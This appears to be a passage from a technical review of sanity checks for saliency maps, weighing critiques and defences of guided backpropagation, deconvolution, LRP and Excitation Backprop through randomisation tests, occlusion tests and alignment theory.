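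Adebayo and colleagues had gone further in 2018, calling some methods "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". This claim is the easiest to dispute because it covers every weight in the network.

### Tasks with a known answer

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld attribute the failure to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there. A trained network also responds to the digit, as it should. The two maps would then look alike and both be right, so their similarity would not be evidence against the saliency method. ImageNet photographs with a single centred object could have a similar effect.

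In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the experimenter uses to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the trained and random networks separately for each task t and add up the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map for image x, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. If the sum contains only ordinary tasks such as MNIST classification, this is the 2018 test. A clear difference on any one task shows that the map depends on the model.

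They built three sets of tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight.

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side in random order. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. A pretrained 18-layer residual network learned to name the object from the espresso group, with about 77% accuracy.

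Like the gradient, guided backpropagation passed all of these tests. Its map for a complete digit differed clearly between the random network and the one trained to spot missing halves. In the images with added shapes, it highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. For an espresso next to a baboon, the fine-tuned network's map marked only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and a pretrained one without fine-tuning gave positive scores to both pictures.

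These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the whole model. They don't show that it depends on the later layers, because the networks that Yona and Greenfeld compared could differ in their early filters too. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained filters remove background from the map. Filters trained to find espressos may remove baboons in the same way, whatever the output weights are. Yona and Greenfeld could have tested this by randomising the fine-tuned network's output layer or by computing the map for "banana" on the espresso picture, but they did neither, and they judged the maps by eye.

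The espresso example counts against the claim that such maps are useless, because someone who saw that map would learn that the network had stopped responding to the baboon. Deconvolution might not do as well, since Mahendran and Vedaldi found its maps nearly uniform across the image and attributed the contrast in the other maps to the forward mask.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that passing the test may be too weak a requirement to distinguish one method from another. Padmanabhan and colleagues, who tested object detectors, also found that the outcome depended on the detector and the object's class as well as the method, so they recommend running the test separately for each class.

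### What the scores measure

Other objections concern how the two maps are compared, because the same method on the same network can look sensitive or insensitive to randomisation depending on the measure. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the similarity between the maps comes from multiplying the map by the input. They ran integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high. But the rank correlation with the original map fell to around zero for both versions as soon as the output layer was randomised.

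Kokhlikyan and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Its maps changed after randomisation with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over that list, so positive and negative values could cancel.

Neither finding helps deconvolution, because it doesn't multiply by the input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues make the same point about guided backpropagation and refer to Sixt and colleagues for why it fails. Excitation Backprop does multiply its signal by the activations of the layer where it stops. But leaving out that last multiplication would not restore information about the class, because the signal has already passed through a chain of non-negative matrices.

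Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialisation, which scales the random weights to the size of each layer. They found that a measure of how badly a map predicts changes in the output rose sharply during the cascade. They suspect that randomisation makes the network's function less smooth, but caution that this depends on how one draws the weights.

The most detailed critique comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. One of their theorems concerns the factor of SSIM that compares the two maps' patterns:

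(2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

If one map is pure noise, the expected covariance σ₁₂ is zero. If both variances are 0.05 and d is 0.0009, the factor is then 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. By the theorem, zero covariance gives the lowest expected score among maps with given means and no negative covariance.

A method that ignored the network and produced new random numbers each time would get an almost perfect result in the test. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise. Ranking methods by how low their SSIM falls is therefore unsafe, because the score reflects both the new weights and the noise in the map.

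The argument does not work in the other direction, because noise can't produce an SSIM close to 1. Binder and colleagues accept the score as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has any effect on the map, but they object to using it to choose between methods that pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Binder and colleagues also softened their complaint in the version of their paper published in 2023, from saying that people often overestimate the test to saying that it "can be overinterpreted".

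Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the test, first in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and again in 2024. They object to the order in which the cascade randomises the layers and to the pairwise similarity measures. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with the increase in the map's complexity after all the parameters are randomised. They report that both variants are more reliable than the original.

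Efficient MPRT randomises every layer at once, so unlike the test that deconvolution and the z+-rule failed, it can't show whether a map depends on the output layer. A method that recovers the image might even do well on it. Nie and colleagues found that the deconvolution map of a trained VGG-16 left out parts of the background, while that of a random one showed the whole photograph. If the extra background counts as extra complexity, this change would improve the method's Efficient MPRT score.

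### What stays the same when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the top layers should change a faithful map by a limited amount. They split the network into a lower part φ, which keeps its trained weights, and an upper part g, which gets random ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, g can't respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar.

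They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the weights up to layer 12 and randomising the rest with five seeds. They used a version of LRP whose settings change from layer to layer. A lake, grass and bare skin stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outlines of a fish, a hat and a golf flagstick kept their scores. When they explained the summed activations of layer 12 instead of a logit, the smooth areas already had low scores.

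Residual networks are also stable because skip connections carry a block's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last stage of a 34-layer residual network, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. If the network's outputs barely change, a faithful map should barely change either, so a method that scored better on the test, which rewards larger changes, would have to be less faithful.

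Their remaining argument is about large activations. Suppose a unit takes input from a set L of large activations and a set S of small ones, with each activation in L being K times each one in S. All the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the total contribution of L is positive, the probability that S contributes at least as much is

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(|L| / |S|))

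where |L| and |S| are the sizes of the two sets. In the small network from the earlier sections, with pixels (2, 1), unit 2 has an activation of 3 and unit 1 an activation of 1. So if a random output layer gives unit 2 a positive contribution, unit 1 matches or exceeds it only about 10% of the time. Parts of the image that excite the network strongly will therefore tend to matter for the output even when the output weights are random.

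The formula also has a limit, because many weak activations can outweigh a few strong ones. With nine units like unit 1 instead of one, the probability rises to 25%. The theorem covers one unit at a time, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples for the whole network.

The step from activations to maps requires a method to score an input at least as high as any input that makes a smaller positive contribution. Several methods provably do this, including the family of LRP rules to which the z+-rule belongs, so the argument covers Excitation Backprop. It does not cover deconvolution, which uses only the weights to send signal back. If one input has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, and another has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, they contribute 3 and 2 to the unit above, but deconvolution sends twice as much signal to the second input.

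These arguments explain why some similarity should survive randomisation, but they don't justify nearly identical maps for two classes when the network keeps all its trained weights, as in the random-logit test of Sixt and colleagues. The large activations are the same for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel", so a map that mostly follows them will be nearly the same for both. This explains the lack of class sensitivity, but it is still a failure. The argument from skip connections doesn't apply here, since VGG-16 has none and no skip connection bypasses the output layer of a residual network.

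Binder and colleagues also object that a network with random upper layers is implausible, and that the test seems unrelated to any use of a well-trained model. But the test does resemble a realistic fault in the training data. If the labels "spaniel" and "Persian cat" were swapped throughout, training could produce the same network with the two sets of output weights exchanged. The map for "spaniel" would then be the old map for "Persian cat", which under the z+-rule looks the same as the old map for "spaniel".

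They propose two refinements: measuring change only at pixels the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Either would be fairer to a method with clean maps. But they admit that the refinements are hard to define formally or must be tailored to each architecture, which loses the original test's main convenience.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues first compared saliency methods on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores, replaced them one after another with a blurred copy, and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than these three methods on the randomisation test.

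It is odd to call a map uninformative about the model if it finds the pixels that matter to the prediction. Blurring also produces less unnatural images than the random pixels that Samek and colleagues used in 2015, because it keeps the local colours.

The two tests can still both be right. When a photograph has one main object, a map can locate it without containing any class-specific information. A test for that information would need pictures with several objects, and would check that removing the region highlighted for each class lowers that class's score more than the others'. Gu and colleagues did something close to this with units in VGG-16 on a picture of a toyshop, and it was the contrastive version of LRP that separated the units.

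The occlusion results are good evidence that these maps help find what the network responds to, but they leave open whether the maps can explain why the network chose one class over another. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is also imperfect, because it produces partly implausible images and its results depend on what replaces the hidden region.

### Maps that align with the image

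More recently, Zheng, Sang and Xu attributed both results to the same mechanism in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+-rule are all what they call negative filtering rules. Such a rule starts from the gradient's backward pass and sets some terms to zero. Whenever this changes the backward signal, it must increase the sum of products between that signal and the activations of the layer below.

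In the small network, the activations below the hidden units are the pixels (2, 1). Multiplying each hidden unit's signal by its weighted sum and adding the results gives the sum of products. For A, the gradient has a signal of −1 at unit 1 and 2 at unit 2, and their weighted sums are 1 and 3, so the total is −1 + 6 = 5. Guided backpropagation removes the −1, so its total is 6. Deconvolution also removes the −1, but it lets a signal of 1 through at unit 3, which is inactive and has a weighted sum of −3, so its total is 6 − 3 = 3.

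The table gives these totals together with the alignment, which Zheng and colleagues define as the cosine similarity between the map and the image.

| Rule | Map for A | Sum of products with (2, 1) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | 6 | 0.95 |
| z+-rule, before normalisation and the last multiplication by the pixels | (2, 2) | 6 | 0.95 |
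| Deconvolution | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.45 |

Deconvolution is therefore not a negative filtering rule, and the theory does not cover it. It has no forward mask, so it adds terms that the gradient leaves out, and these can point away from the image. Nie and colleagues treated the pooling switches in a max-pooling network as a rough substitute for the mask. One could try to extend the theory in the same way, but Zheng and colleagues don't attempt this. The theory does cover Excitation Backprop, through the z+-rule, and for A the finished map, (0.67, 0.33), points in the same direction as the image.

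Theorem 1 of the paper states that in a random network with one hidden layer, any negative filtering rule gives approximately the input image, provided there are enough filters and they have mean zero and no preferred direction. Nie and colleagues had proved this for the special case of guided backpropagation with Gaussian weights.

Theorem 2 is meant to extend the result to deeper networks. It assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. Under these assumptions, a signal arriving at the hidden layer that is proportional to the activations produces a map at least as well aligned with the image as a signal made of independent random values with the same distribution.

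Two perpendicular filters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), show why. On the image (2, 1) their activations are 2 and 1. Weighting the filters by these activations gives 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2, 1), the image itself. Weighting them equally gives (1, 1), which has an alignment of 0.95 with the image. So a rule that aligns the signal with the activations at one layer should align it better at the next layer down. Zheng and colleagues call this cascade alignment. Random weights in the upper layers don't disturb it, which would explain why the maps survive the test.

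The step from one layer to many is the weakest part. The theorem assumes a signal perfectly aligned with the activations, but in a real network the alignment is only partial. It also assumes that the filters are mutually perpendicular, which can be impossible. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so at most 27 such filters can be mutually perpendicular, but the first layer of VGG-16 has 64. Theorem 1 calls for as many filters as possible, while Theorem 2 limits their number. Zheng and colleagues argue that random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. They measured this in VGG-16 and found that it held for random weights but less well for trained ones.

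### Testing the alignment theory

The most direct test started from the gradient and switched layers to a negative filtering rule one at a time, from the top down. In both a trained and a random VGG-16, alignment with the image rose as more layers switched. Alignment was much higher in the random network, as expected from the theorems. Sending back the activations themselves gave better alignment than any of the rules.

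Zheng and colleagues then ran three experiments that were supposed to separate their theory from earlier ones.

For the comparison with Nie and colleagues, they drew the random weights from three distributions. Weights drawn uniformly from a ring, which has no preferred direction, gave about the same alignment as Gaussian weights. Weights with each entry drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions over others, did significantly worse and distorted the colours. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of random weights can affect the maps in such a test. Nie and colleagues proved their theorem only for Gaussian weights, so the result does not count against them.

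Zheng and colleagues challenged the rank-one theory of Sixt and colleagues by deleting weights instead of randomising them. In one dense layer they kept only 0.25% of the inputs, and in convolutional layers only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much more of their content than under randomisation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps are not inherently insensitive to the top layers, whereas the rank-one theory, on their reading, predicts that no change there can matter. But the theory excludes limits with columns of zeros or perpendicular columns, and deleting nearly all the connections pushes a network towards such matrices. The experiment shows that maps can depend on which connections exist, but it does not contradict the finding that they hardly depend on the particular values of the later weights.

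The experiment responding to Binder and colleagues started the backward pass at a chosen layer, once from the largest 10% of its activations and once from the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two maps differed noticeably when the pass started in the lower layers, but both matched the ordinary map when it started in the higher layers. Starting from a higher layer, the method therefore doesn't need large activations to produce the ordinary map. For the z+-rule, however, the rank-one theory predicts the same outcome, because after enough layers it no longer matters which activations the pass started from.

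The theory explains why the two kinds of test conflict. A pixel with a high score feeds many active units, so hiding it disturbs the network and usually affects the decision. Randomising the upper layers' weights leaves those units active, so the map stays the same. Both results can occur even if the map contains no information about a particular class.

### Information used, or information available

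Zheng and colleagues present their account as a defence. They argue that a map shows which information from the image the network uses in its decision, and that people have misread it as a score for each pixel. In their view, even a negative value represents information the network uses, not evidence against the class.

This concedes most of what the critics said. A map that is not a score can't show which pixels favoured "spaniel" over "Persian cat". The word "used" is also too strong, because the map looks nearly the same when the upper layers are random and the network's decision is arbitrary. More accurately, the map shows information that the lower layers have let through, which is therefore available to the decision.

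A backward pass can still be useful for seeing what a network's features respond to. Zheng and colleagues start the pass from the activations of successive layers and look at what disappears. Colour tends to disappear in the lower layers and background in the higher ones. In one example, the network mistook a photograph of a loupe for a tub. As they moved up the layers, a drain and a human figure came to dominate, and they inferred that these features had misled the network. That seems plausible, but it is only one picture, and covering the drain would have been a simple check. This use is close to what Zeiler and Fergus wanted from deconvolution in 2013.

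Zheng and colleagues also feed the map back into the network as an image. Their measure, key information sufficiency, is 1 minus the relative change in the last layer's features, weighted by the output weights for the class. It equals 1 if the map has the same effect as the original image. They tested it with guided backpropagation on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The values fell into two groups, one above zero and one below, and the network classified images in the higher group correctly more often.

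They repeated this with backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains the network to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger is present. The map alone was enough to keep the decision for two kinds of attack but not for two others. They suggest that some triggers work by themselves while others need the rest of the image.

These results are better evidence about the network than about the map. A guided backpropagation map looks like an edge drawing of the photograph, so a network that recognises the photograph may well recognise the map. The obvious comparisons would have been an ordinary edge detector's output and a guided map for the wrong class. If either preserved the network's decision equally well, the measure would show how much the network relies on edges.

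### Standing in 2025 and 2026

Most of this debate now uses guided backpropagation and LRP to represent the whole family. Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all experimented with guided backpropagation but not deconvolution. Wang and colleagues still include deconvolution in their 2024 review as a way to show which pattern activates a unit. They say a clear drawback of both deconvolution and guided backpropagation is that neither can identify negative influences on the output.

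Excitation Backprop is now used mainly through its rule, which composite LRP applies only in the convolutional layers. The evidence supports this better than applying the rule in every layer.

Recent reviewers have moved away from simply passing or failing a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from 2026, treats failed sanity checks as one of several problems that follow from a method's assumptions, alongside sensitivity to the reference image and disagreement between methods. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. One of the assumptions is the conservation rule, which fixes the quantity that a method passes from layer to layer. Excitation Backprop is a good reason to report more than this rule, because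 its shares add up to 1 at every layer and information about the class is still lost.

The methods are also harder to apply to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information between them through a mechanism called attention. Most transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so deconvolution has no ReLU step where it would differ from the gradient, and Excitation Backprop loses the guarantee that responses are never negative. Other researchers have extended LRP to attention.

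Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, changed the network instead. Their Hindered Transformer keeps each patch's information separate until the end, then sums the patches' contributions to form the final representation. To make a saliency map, they apply the output weights for a class to each patch's contribution, so the scores add up to the logit. Replacing the output weights therefore affects the map directly, with no backward pass in which the effect could fade. This design loses some accuracy, and the method can't explain networks already trained in the usual way.
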